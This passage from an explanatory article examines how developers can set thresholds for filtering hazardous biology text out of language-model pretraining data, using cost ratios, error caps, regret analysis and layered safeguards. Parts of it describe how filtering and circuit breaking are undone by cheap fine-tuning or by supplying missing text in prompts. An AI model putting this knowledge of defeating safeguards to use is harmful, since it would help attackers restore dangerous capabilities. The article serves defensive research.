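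| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Moving from B to C helps most with information that has tens or hundreds of sources. It makes almost no difference for information with a thousand sources, though information that common is also the easiest to find without a model. In practice the misses aren't independent. The filter may miss all the sources that use the same unusual wording, so it works better than the table indicates for some information and much worse for other information.

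Hazardous documents also differ in how dangerous they are. If 1% of them carry 90% of the danger, an average R of 100 means an R of 9,000 for that 1% and about 10 for the rest. A filter with 99% recall could then miss 90% of the danger, if the 1% it misses are the most dangerous documents.

### Can the developer correct a mistake later?

Adding lost data back to a model is easier than removing knowledge, so a developer who is unsure might start with a strict filter and loosen it later. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models of 800 million parameters. They trained a model without text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, then trained it further on one subject at a time. It became about as good at each subject as a model that had seen the same text during pretraining. They also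 applied an unlearning method to a model trained on all the text. The method seemed to work at first, but further training on about half a million tokens reversed most of the unlearning.

The argument has a simple form. Let A be the cost of adding the text back, T the cost of training again with a stricter filter, and q the chance that the strict filter turns out to be right. Starting loose costs qT on average in later corrections, and starting strict costs (1 − q)A. The strict start is cheaper when

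q > A / (A + T),

which has the same form as the rule for a single document. If adding the text back takes 1% of the computation of a full training run, a 1% chance that the strict filter is right is enough to justify starting with it.

That sum includes only the cost of corrections, not the harm that occurs before the developer makes them. The harm from an attack during that time can't be undone, and neither can a death that a treatment would have prevented if it had not been delayed.

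Adding text back is also harder than the experiment suggests. Roland and colleagues had labelled subjects with about 40 million tokens each, but the documents lost at point C are mixed with the hazardous ones. A developer who wants only the harmless ones back needs a better classifier or a lot of reviewing. The amount of text also matters, since O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 300 million tokens of biological risk text and they still scored well below the unfiltered model on the tests. The developer must also repeat at least some of the refusal training and safety testing after adding new knowledge.

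T is large but finite for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it and train another. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw those copies, so T is in effect infinite. The case for starting with a strict filter is therefore strongest for an open release, since the developer can publish a version with more knowledge later.

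But anything that makes the developer's correction easier also helps an attacker, who can train a downloaded model on the missing text. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their largest filtered models needed to match an unfiltered one. Models trained on document-filtered data needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, while those trained with single tokens removed needed 13 times as much. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore works best against people who lack the missing text or the skill to train on it.

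### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer could train two models, one with the hazardous subject and one without, instead of choosing between them. Vetted scientists would use the first and everyone else the second. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a blunt instrument because each version needs its own training run, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

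Roland and colleagues, mostly at AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a way to get both versions from one run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is related to the gradient masking that Shilov and colleagues tested. For each sensitive subject, it adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network learns from it only part of the time. During training on general text, a random module is sometimes active, so the main network learns to work with or without one. Afterwards, the developer can keep the virology module for some users and delete it for others.

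In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate filtered model for each set of topics. On the topics the developer wanted to keep, GRAM scored 0.95 and the separate models 0.96 in effective computation, where 1 matches a model trained on all the text. GRAM also came close to separate filtering on the four real subjects, with one training run instead of five. Its four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations.

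A virology module makes a hazard filter's false positives less harmful, because vetted researchers can still benefit from a harmless virology paper that the classifier wrongly sends there. If 80% of the paper's value comes from such researchers, the loss from flagging it falls to a fifth. If R, the ratio of the harm from a missed hazardous document to this loss, was 100, it rises to 500. The threshold then falls from about 1% to 0.2%, so the developer can flag far more text.

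Like gradient masking, GRAM may reduce the harm from missed documents, which would favor a threshold that removes fewer documents. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data and then deleted the modules after training. The remaining model scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained with ordinary filtering; a lower score means better removal. But these labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that look unlike the ones it catches. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

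It is unknown whether GRAM would work in a commercial model. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. They don't know how the method interacts with post-training, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

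An open release loses part of the benefit because the developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the model. A wrongly flagged paper would then be lost to everyone who downloads the model. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, though AE Studio has an interest in the method's success.

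### Is filtering worth what it removes?

The best argument for removing too much is that the loss may be modest, while missing a hazardous document carries a small chance of millions of deaths. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* gives a preliminary estimate that leaving out less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. If that is right, a filter could remove several harmless papers for each dangerous one and still keep most of biology. Few users would notice, because someone asking about a prescription or a biology exam doesn't need advanced virology, and the specialists who do could apply for a version of the model that includes it.

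Doubters think this underestimates how much data must be removed. A filter that removes only text directly about weapons may barely change what a capable model can do, because the model can work out the missing parts from ordinary biology and chemistry. A filter broad enough to prevent that would also remove much of the useful science. And a model that can search the web and read papers may regain in minutes what the developer removed at great expense. Doubters therefore think the developer should keep the knowledge and focus on controlling how people use it. The present danger may also be small. Enikos quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who considers the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

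The published experiments support parts of both cases. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter harmed performance on neighbouring subjects, as the doubters would expect, while O'Brien and colleagues' filters reduced general ability only a little. The doubters mainly worry that a model could reason well enough to reconstruct missing knowledge, and neither experiment used such a model. But Roland and colleagues found, as Maiwald and colleagues had with proteins, that larger filtered models are better at the removed subject in absolute terms. The estimate about PubMed dates from 2023, when models were much worse at filling such gaps.

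The two sides disagree partly because they have different products in mind. The case against over-removal is strongest for a model that runs on the developer's servers, searches the web and serves many scientists, because the developer can monitor its use and a web search would restore most of what the filter removes. Over-removal makes more sense for an open-weight model aimed at the general public, because the developer can't control it after release and specialists can use other models. A developer could settle the matter for either product by giving biologists and supervised novices a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same capable model, both with web search, and measuring how much each group loses with the filtered version.

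## How can a threshold be chosen when the costs cannot be pinned down?

The invented figures for harm and loss gave values of R from 1 to 10,000, and the formula for known costs can't help a developer whose range is that wide. Other methods don't need an exact ratio. Some replace it with a limit on one kind of error or on the amount of data removed, and others compare the thresholds over a range of ratios. Each method gives an answer for points A, B and C, but the answers sometimes differ.

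### Capping the missed documents

In Neyman–Pearson classification, the developer sets a maximum acceptable rate for one type of error, then picks the threshold that meets this cap with the lowest rate of the other. Suppose the cap on misses is 5%. Point A misses 20% of the hazardous documents, so it fails. Points B and C both pass, and the developer picks B because it loses fewer harmless documents.

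The method needs neither costs nor a base rate. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, see not needing a base rate as a clear advantage, because the mix of examples in a training set often reflects how hard they were to collect. For instance, engineers may have to break machines on purpose to get examples of faults, so the share of faults in their data doesn't indicate how often machines fail.

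Even so, every cap implies a cost ratio that nobody has stated. A theorem called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best classifier under a cap removes every document whose likelihood ratio, L, is above some cutoff k. The rule for known costs has the same form, with a cutoff of (1 − π) / (πR). A developer whose cap leads to a cutoff of k is therefore acting as if

R = (1 − π) / (πk),

which is 999 / k in the invented corpus. With only three points to choose from, the cap implies a range. B is the best of the three only if R is between 53 and 999. Tightening the cap from 5% to 4.9% would force the developer to use C, which makes sense only if R is above 999. Scott and Nowak point out that nobody can make this conversion precisely without knowing how the scores of each class are distributed. They suggest using whichever number, the cap or the cost ratio, the user can set more realistically.

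A developer can also exceed the cap without noticing. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold for each that kept the sample error rate at or below 5%. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

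Their remedy is to hold out some labelled examples of the class whose error rate is capped and set the threshold strictly enough that the cap probably holds. For a hazard filter, the developer would score held-out hazardous documents and sort them by score. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 5%, the developer needs at least 59 of these documents, and with exactly 59 the filter has to catch them all. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. With 1,000 held-out documents the filter could miss 38, so even with a fairly large sample, a developer who wants to promise 5% has to measure 3.8% or less. To promise 1%, the developer needs at least 299 documents, and with exactly 299 the filter has to catch them all.

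Finding even that few examples takes a lot of reading. In the invented corpus, a reader would have to go through about 59,000 random documents to find 59 hazardous ones. Using ready-made examples such as research papers would avoid this work, but the guarantee would then cover only research papers, because the method assumes that the held-out documents come from the same distribution as the documents the filter will face. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation. O'Brien and colleagues' measured recall of 98% has the same weakness.

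Tong and colleagues show one way to choose a cap on misses. Using data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing, they plotted the false alarm rate that each possible cap would bring, with a band for uncertainty. From the plot, they suggested a cap of 20% on missed killings for someone who would accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. A developer who set a cap this way would at least know beforehand what false alarm rate to expect. But the cap would then depend partly on how good the classifier is, not only on how dangerous the documents are.

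### Fixing the amount of data to remove

With a data budget, the developer instead fixes the share of the corpus to remove, as Glarou and Jaggi did with 20% of tokens and O'Brien and colleagues apparently did with 5% of their annealing data. In the invented corpus, a budget of 1% allows only point A, because B removes 1.09% of all documents. The developer would use B with a budget of either 2% or 5%, because C removes 5.09%.

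A budget is attractive because it needs no calibrated scores and no labelled sample of the corpus. It can also be justified when there is surplus text. A developer who has collected 5% more text than the training run can use must drop the surplus anyway, and may as well drop the documents that look most hazardous. Removing more than the surplus needs a different justification. Scott and Nowak describe a similar case in network security, where the operator of an intrusion detector sets the alarm rate to match the number of alarms the available staff can check.

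The weakness of a budget is that it doesn't limit misses. If the classifier is worse than expected on the real corpus, a developer with a budget will miss more hazardous documents, which isn't easy to see, whereas one with a well-measured cap on misses will visibly lose more harmless documents. A budget of 5% would also remove five million documents from a corpus of 100 million even if none were hazardous.

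| Rule | Point chosen | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 20% of hazardous documents | A | 2.5 to 53 |
| Miss at most 5% | B | 53 to 999 |
| Miss at most 1% | C | Above 999 |
| Remove at most 1% of the corpus | A | 2.5 to 53 |
| Remove at most 5% | B | 53 to 999 |
| Remove at most 6% | C | Above 999 |

A developer can also set both limits at once. B is the only point that misses at most 5% of hazardous documents and loses at most 1% of harmless ones. No point keeps both rates at or below 1%, so a developer who wanted that would have to relax one of the limits or build a better classifier.

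*Error control for support vector machines* (2007) describes minimax classification, which minimises the larger of the two error rates and has no number to set. B and C tie under this rule because the larger rate is 5% for both. But the rule treats missing 1% of the hazardous documents as exactly as bad as losing 1% of the harmless ones. In the invented corpus, this equates missing 1,000 hazardous documents with losing 999,000 harmless ones, which is a strong assumption about costs.

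### Plotting the choice over a range of ratios

A developer who can give a rough range for R can plot each threshold's cost across it. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, designed a plot in which each operating point becomes a straight line. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

x = πR / (πR + 1 − π).

In the invented corpus, x is R / (R + 999), which is 0.09 at R = 100 and 0.5 at R = 999. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost, that of getting every document wrong. Each line starts at the false positive rate on the left, where only losses matter, and ends at the miss rate on the right, where only misses matter. The line for B rises from 1% to 5% and the line for C falls from 5% to 1%, so they cross at x = 0.5. At any x, the lowest line belongs to the best threshold for that cost ratio.

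The plot should also include the two trivial choices that need no classifier: keeping every document and deleting every document. At least one of the three points beats both when R is between 2.5 and about 95,000. This check is easy to forget. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of ways to train decision trees on one dataset, which had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At the two most extreme ratios, 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, none of the trees beat the better of the two trivial choices.

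Such a plot shows whether a disagreement about R matters. If one adviser puts R at 100 and another at 800, both should choose B, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Two advisers who put R at 800 and 1,200 are much closer together, but the first should choose B and the second C. Even then, whichever of them is wrong, the mistake costs about as much as 800,000 lost documents, which is less than a fifth of the total cost. By contrast, if R is 1,200, choosing A instead of C costs as much as 18 million lost documents. Advisers should therefore spend most of their discussion ruling out thresholds that are badly wrong for some plausible R.

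Medicine has a similar plot, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its horizontal axis is the threshold probability, meaning the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would want treatment. For a hazard filter this is 1 / (1 + R). The vertical axis is the net benefit, which in terms of documents is

net benefit = hazardous documents removed − (harmless documents lost / R).

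The table gives the net benefit for the invented corpus. Having no filter scores zero.

| | R = 30 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 73,340 | 78,002 | 79,800 | 79,933 |
| Point B | 61,700 | 85,010 | 94,001 | 94,667 |
| Point C | −67,500 | 49,050 | 94,005 | 97,335 |

At R = 100, using point B is as good as removing 85,010 hazardous documents and no harmless ones. At R = 30, using point C is worse than using no filter.

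Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a test or model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. In their invented example, 10% of men with a suspicious blood test have an aggressive prostate cancer. Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit only up to a threshold of 20%, because they think nobody could reasonably demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. A statistical model beats the alternatives except at thresholds below 2 or 3%. A doctor who considers a missed cancer 4 times as bad as a needless biopsy should therefore use the same model as one who considers it 30 times as bad.

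*Decision curve analysis revisited* observes that the ratio is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. This causes few problems in medicine, because each patient can apply a personal cutoff to the same prediction. The comparison with medicine fails on this point, because a developer has to choose one cutoff for everybody who will use the model or could suffer from its misuse.

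The choice depends on which ratios count as reasonable, so the developer should say why the range starts and ends where it does. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* explains in one sentence that it uses thresholds from 5% to 20% because these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5% but below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. If one threshold is best over the whole range, the developer can use it. With a range from 30 to 3,000, each of the three points is best for some ratios, so the developer can't choose between them from the plot alone.

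### Minimising the largest regret

The regret of a threshold is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best threshold for the true value of R. Drummond and Holte describe "regret graphs", which Hilden and Glasziou published in 1996 for medical decisions. In those graphs the costs are known and the chance of disease varies, whereas here the base rate is known and R varies. A developer using minimax regret finds the largest regret each threshold could have within the range of R, then picks the threshold with the smallest such value.

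Each threshold's cost rises in a straight line with R, and the best choice at any R is the threshold with the lowest cost. A threshold's regret is the gap between its cost and that lowest cost. This gap is always largest at one end of the range, so the developer needs to check only R = 30 and R = 3,000. The regrets in the table are in units of one lost document.

| | Regret at R = 30 | Regret at R = 3,000 | Largest regret |
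|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0 | 52,204,800 | 52.2 million |
| Point B | 349,200 | 8,004,000 | 8.0 million |
| Point C | 4,225,200 | 0 | 4.2 million |

The method gives C. If R turns out to be 30, the developer will have thrown away far too much text, but that is a smaller mistake than using B when R is 3,000.

The choice depends heavily on the top of the range. If the developer had stopped at 2,000 instead of 3,000, the largest regret for B would be 4.0 million and the method would choose B. The choice switches to C at about 2,055. The bottom of the range matters much less. With the top at 3,000, the method chooses C however low the bottom is, because the regret from over-filtering cannot exceed the 4,995,000 documents that C loses. The regret from under-filtering has no such limit, so anyone can make the method choose the strictest filter by adding a high enough value of R to the range.

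The choice also depends on the unit of regret. The table assumes that the developer knows what a lost document costs and is unsure about a miss. If the developer instead knows the harm of a miss and doubts the value of the lost text, regret should be in units of one missed document, which means dividing each entry by R. The largest regrets are then about 17,400 for A, 11,600 for B and 140,800 for C, so B becomes the choice, even though the range of R is the same. The underlying difficulty, as Drummond and Holte explain, is that a ratio does not fix the size of the costs. Costs of 2 and 1 have the same ratio as costs of 20 and 10, but mistakes cost ten times as much in the second case. Both costs are uncertain for a hazard filter, so a developer should try both units and distrust the method if they lead to different choices.

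The answer also depends on which thresholds are compared. If the developer could use a fourth point with a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, its largest regret in the original units would be 3.5 million, the lowest of the four. Since a real classifier's threshold can be set anywhere, minimax regret usually leads to a compromise like this.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each value of R is. Drummond and Holte favour Adams and Hand's (1999) proposal that experts put rough probabilities on the range. If the cost of a lost document is fixed, total cost rises in a straight line with R, so only the average value of R matters. A developer who has no idea where in the range R lies might spread the probability evenly from 30 to 3,000. The average is then 1,515, and C is best. Another developer who knows just as little might think that R is as likely to be between 30 and 300 as between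 300 and 3,000, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average is then about 645, and B is best.

### Is it worth finding out more before choosing?

More information about R is valuable only if it could change the threshold. A developer who is sure that R is between 60 and 900 should use B and has no reason to pay for a better estimate. If R is instead equally likely to be 30, 300 or 3,000, its average is 1,110, and a developer who has to choose now should use C, at an average cost of about 6.1 million lost documents. A developer who could learn R before choosing would use A, B or C as appropriate, at an average cost of about 3.8 million. Learning R exactly is therefore worth about 2.3 million lost documents, or $2.3 million at the invented price of $1 per document. A study that only narrowed the range would be worth less.

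A developer who has to set a threshold today should go by the best estimates available, even if they are uncertain. The 2019 guide gives the example of someone rushing home who can take either of two buses. If past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, the traveller should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The uncertainty matters for deciding whether to wait and measure again. Vickers (2023) recommends value-of-information calculations to allow for small samples.

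Improving the classifier has an advantage over studying the cost ratio R, because it reduces losses whatever R is. Suppose further work halved the false positive rate at each level of recall. A developer at point C would then lose about 2.5 million fewer documents without missing any more hazardous ones. Not knowing R would also matter less. For R between 30 and 3,000, the largest regret for C would fall from 4.2 million to 1.9 million.

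It seems practical to use more computation for classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that building and running their complete two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. Doubling that would still add little to the total. However, more computation doesn't guarantee fewer errors, and the limit may be a shortage of labelled examples of hazardous text.

Training small test models is a more expensive way to get information. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. A $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs, which is little compared with the cost of a $100 million training run. Test models are most useful for catching a filter that looks good on paper but fails in practice, as Chen and colleagues' two-step filter did. Rathi and Radford report that researchers have mostly neglected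 data filtering beyond a few studies, so there is also little earlier work to rely on instead.

Test models can show what a model learns from the documents that one threshold keeps and another removes, but not how many people would misuse that knowledge, which is the source of most of the uncertainty in R. They are also too noisy to separate similar thresholds, so it makes sense to test only thresholds that are far apart, such as A and C, and only if the result could change the developer's choice. Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one. Labelling a few thousand documents from between the two thresholds costs much less than training test models, so a developer should normally do that first.

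### Do these methods avoid the value judgement?

A sceptic could object that all of these methods still require a judgement about how much knowledge to give up for safety, which the developer makes when setting the cap, the budget or the range. A developer who says that a 5% cap avoids putting a price on human lives has still decided that catching the remaining 5% isn't worth removing more harmless documents. The numbers can also make an arbitrary choice look scientific. A developer who wanted to keep more data could set the top of the range at 2,000 so that minimax regret favoured B, then report that the method supported the decision.

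The judgement does remain, but it is easier to examine in this form. People outside the team cannot judge a threshold of 0.939 or 0.0105, but a biosecurity expert or an immunologist can dispute a promise to miss at most 5% of hazardous documents. They can also work out which cost ratios would justify the promise and ask whether the developer believes those ratios. To avoid picking a range of cost ratios for the result it gives, the developer could publish the range and the reasons for it before calculating anything, then report how far each end would have to move to change the choice. In the example, readers would learn that the choice between B and C depends on whether a missed document could plausibly be more than about 2,000 times as bad as a lost one.

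## How do later safeguards change the best threshold?

Whether a missed document could be 2,000 times as bad as a lost one depends partly on what the developer does after pretraining. A model that has learned something dangerous may still refuse to discuss it, and if it doesn't, another classifier may block its answer. These later safeguards make each miss less harmful, but they don't bring back the harmless documents that the filter removed. A developer with good safeguards can therefore set a higher threshold and keep more data, but it is hard to know how well those safeguards stop misuse of the knowledge that this particular filter let through.

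### Discounting the cost of a miss

Suppose later safeguards stop a share d of the misuse that missed documents would otherwise permit. The expected cost of a miss is then multiplied by (1 − d), and so is the cost ratio:

R = R₀ × (1 − d),

where R₀ is the ratio without later safeguards. The table takes R₀ = 3,000 and picks the best of the three points in the invented corpus.

| Later safeguards | d | R | Best point |
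|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in a plain open-weight release | 0% | 3,000 | C |
| Good | 90% | 300 | B |
| Very good | 99% | 30 | A |
| Good in general, but weak on what this filter missed | 50% | 1,500 | C |

The best threshold switches from C to B when d passes about 67%, and from B to A when d passes about 98%. If d were above about 99.92%, R would fall below 2.5 and the developer should use no filter.

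A higher threshold doesn't necessarily increase the overall danger. Point A misses 20,000 hazardous documents, but if later safeguards stop 99% of the resulting misuse, the remaining harm equals that of 200 misses with no safeguards. An open-weight release at point C leaves more harm, equal to that of 1,000 such misses.

A high estimate of d needs strong evidence, because small differences in d matter so much at that level. Raising d from 98% to 99% halves R from 60 to 30 and moves the best point from B to A. To be 95% confident that d is at least 99%, a developer would need to stop every one of 299 misuse attempts, and the attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers.

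If the developer is unsure of d, only its average matters, as with R. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that d is 99% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. A would be best if d were 99%, and C if it were 50%. The average is 89.2%, which gives an R of 324 and makes B the best choice. Most of that R comes from the 50% case, so a developer should worry more about how badly the safeguards might fail than about how well they usually perform.

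### Do the safeguards fail together?

The usual argument for layers of protection is that their failure rates multiply, which is true only if the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this rule and criticizes people for recommending layers without saying what one is worth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the result depends on independence. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases, in which case nine of them would add nothing.

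Most real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and whose failures have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

At point B, the filter misses 5% of hazardous documents. Suppose the later safeguards would fail on 10% of all hazardous documents. If the failures were independent, 0.5% would get past both. With a correlation of 0.31, 2.5% would get past both, so the later safeguards would stop only half of what the filter missed. That cuts d from 90% to 50% and moves the best point from B to C.

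A correlation of 0.31 sounds misleadingly modest, and correlation is even more misleading for a strict filter. At point C, where the filter misses only 1%, the correlation can't go above 0.30, and at that value the later safeguards stop nothing that the filter missed. It is better to measure d directly, for example by taking hazardous documents that the filter is known to have missed, writing requests that depend on their contents, and counting how many requests the later safeguards stop. Even a test with 50 such documents could distinguish a d of 90%, where the safeguards would stop about 45 requests, from a d of 50%, where they would stop about 25. When the choice is between B and C, the test documents should come from between those two thresholds, because the choice affects only those documents.

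This measurement also avoids a mismatch in the formula, which assumes that both layers screen the same input. A hazard filter screens documents, while later safeguards screen requests, which an attacker can reword to get past them. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often confuse, each of which needs its own answer: whether the same harmful subjects get past each layer when the attacker adapts to that layer, whether the same prompt gets past both, and how well the complete system resists attack.

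Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older language models. They couldn't show that failures of any two safeguards were more correlated than the results of two runs of one attack on an unprotected model, which already had a correlation of 0.62. For pairs without the dedicated safety classifier, 71% of the shared failure disappeared once they adjusted for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request. Some harmful requests seem hard for any safeguard to stop. Estimates that combined tests of single safeguards also overstated the strength of the whole system. The safety classifier, the best of the seven, let through 3% of attempts under one kind of attack and 19% under another, so d also depends on who is attacking.

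### Where shared failures come from

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that different people wrote independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. The paper also describes a recent preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, which found a similar pattern in code from twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

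For a hazard filter, the most obvious shared cause of failure is the definition of harm. A developer might write one policy on dangerous biology and use it to label training data, to teach the model when to refuse, and to build the classifier that checks answers. If the policy leaves out a technique, that technique can get past all three, and adding more classifiers based on the same policy wouldn't help.

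Labels can cause the same problem even when the definition is sound. Developers often use a large language model to label examples for a smaller classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did with web pages. If the same large model also labels examples for a classifier on user requests, both classifiers may learn its mistakes. Both may also be weak on text in less common languages or with unusual terminology, because their training data contained little of it.

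A later safeguard is worth more if it fails in different cases from the filter. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer such a technique even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer could add either a safeguard that stops 90% of misuse in general but only 50% of what the filter missed, or one that stops 80% in both cases. With R₀ = 3,000, the first leaves R at 1,500 and the second cuts it to 600. The second does worse in a general test, but it protects better against leakage and lets the developer keep the four million documents between B and C.

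### What happens when someone alters the model?

Safeguards added after pretraining can help only while they remain in place. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further on text they choose, and O'Brien and colleagues note that this consistently defeated earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Their own filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological risk, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining.

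One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. Before any tampering, it was about as effective as filtering. But it wore off quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which didn't affect the filtered models' scores. Someone adapting an open-weight model for innocent purposes could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident. A developer choosing a threshold for an open release shouldn't count such a safeguard towards d unless it survives this kind of fine-tuning.

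Filtering has a different weakness, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Models with filtering alone did well when given the abstract, but those that also had circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even then. Circuit breaking also improved resistance to some other attacks, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

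The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false information about biological threats. This didn't clearly help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. So a second safeguard needs to be tested together with the filter, even when it seems certain to help.

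### What does cheap recovery do to the value of recall?

How much protection 10,000 steps gives is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 and say that reversing the filter's effect would cost less than $100. The second estimate may be too low, since the filtered models hadn't caught up by the end of the run, but even ten times as much would deter few serious attackers.

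Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model on the removed viral proteins brought its predictions up to the unfiltered model's level for $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. At 650 million parameters, though, recovering predictions for the proteins of especially dangerous viruses took less than half as much computation as for those of bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses. Even fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would allow, restored part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations.

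These prices leave out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, most of which are in public databases, but less so for hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, and suggest that collecting suitable text might take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, even though they cover relatively harmless knowledge.

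Cheap recovery lowers the value of extra recall because it helps only against people who can't restore what the filter removed. Let s be the share of expected misuse that would come from people who can. If removal does nothing to stop them, the formula becomes

R = R₀ × (1 − s) × (1 − d),

with d measured on the misuse that remains. For an open-weight release with R₀ = 3,000 and no later safeguards, C is still the best point if s is 50%, but B is best if s is 70%. This runs against the natural idea that a fragile safeguard should be made stricter to compensate. A developer who loses another four million documents gains nothing against an attacker who already has the missing papers and $100.

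The value of s could also rise after release, because one skilled person could restore the knowledge and pass the altered model to people who lack the skill. A loose filter may then be best, but only because no threshold would protect much. A developer in this position should ask whether to release the model at all, or whether someone can control access to the missing data, as Maiwald and colleagues suggest.

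### When does one safeguard make another more useful?

In the basic formula, later safeguards substitute for the filter, so the filter needs less recall when they are better. This fits a hosted model where a classifier blocks dangerous answers, because the classifier can block an answer whether or not the knowledge came from a missed document.

Safeguards can also reinforce each other when they block different routes to the same harm. Suppose that R₀ is 3,000 and that 80% of the misuse would go ahead anyway, because people could give the model the missing text. Extra recall then affects only the other 20%, so R is 600 and B is the best point. If circuit breaking reduced the 80% to 20%, attackers could no longer get around the filter so easily. R would rise to 2,400, and the stricter filter at C would be best. C would remain best even if circuit breaking also stopped half of the misuse of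 missed knowledge, since R would still be 1,200.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a hazardous paper with a search tool, a person could probably find it with the same tool, so the model may add little. In that case, circuit breaking is less valuable than the example implies. It is more valuable when people have the text but need help to understand or apply it.

Filtering can also change how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford cite separate studies by Longpre, Maini, Li and their colleagues, which found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to teach to handle toxic requests. Rathi and Radford expected the same for medicine, so they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Removing medical tokens made this easier to teach, while filtering whole documents made it harder. The model that could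 see medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model only has to recognise words it hasn't been trained on to refuse a filtered subject, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, which is harder to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge, which depends on a small set of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge. The explanation also implies a limit on refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train one to discuss the first and refuse the second.

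This is a reason for a developer who filters whole documents to test refusals at more than one threshold. If a lower threshold makes refusals less precise, counting only the lost documents understates the harm of lowering it. Rathi and Radford tested refusals only on models filtered at their default threshold, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### One classifier in two safeguards

Safeguards most clearly share failures when they rely on the same classifier. In Glarou and Jaggi's system, one classifier chose the documents to remove and also picked the highest-scoring of them for a second safeguard, called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting these highest-scoring documents.

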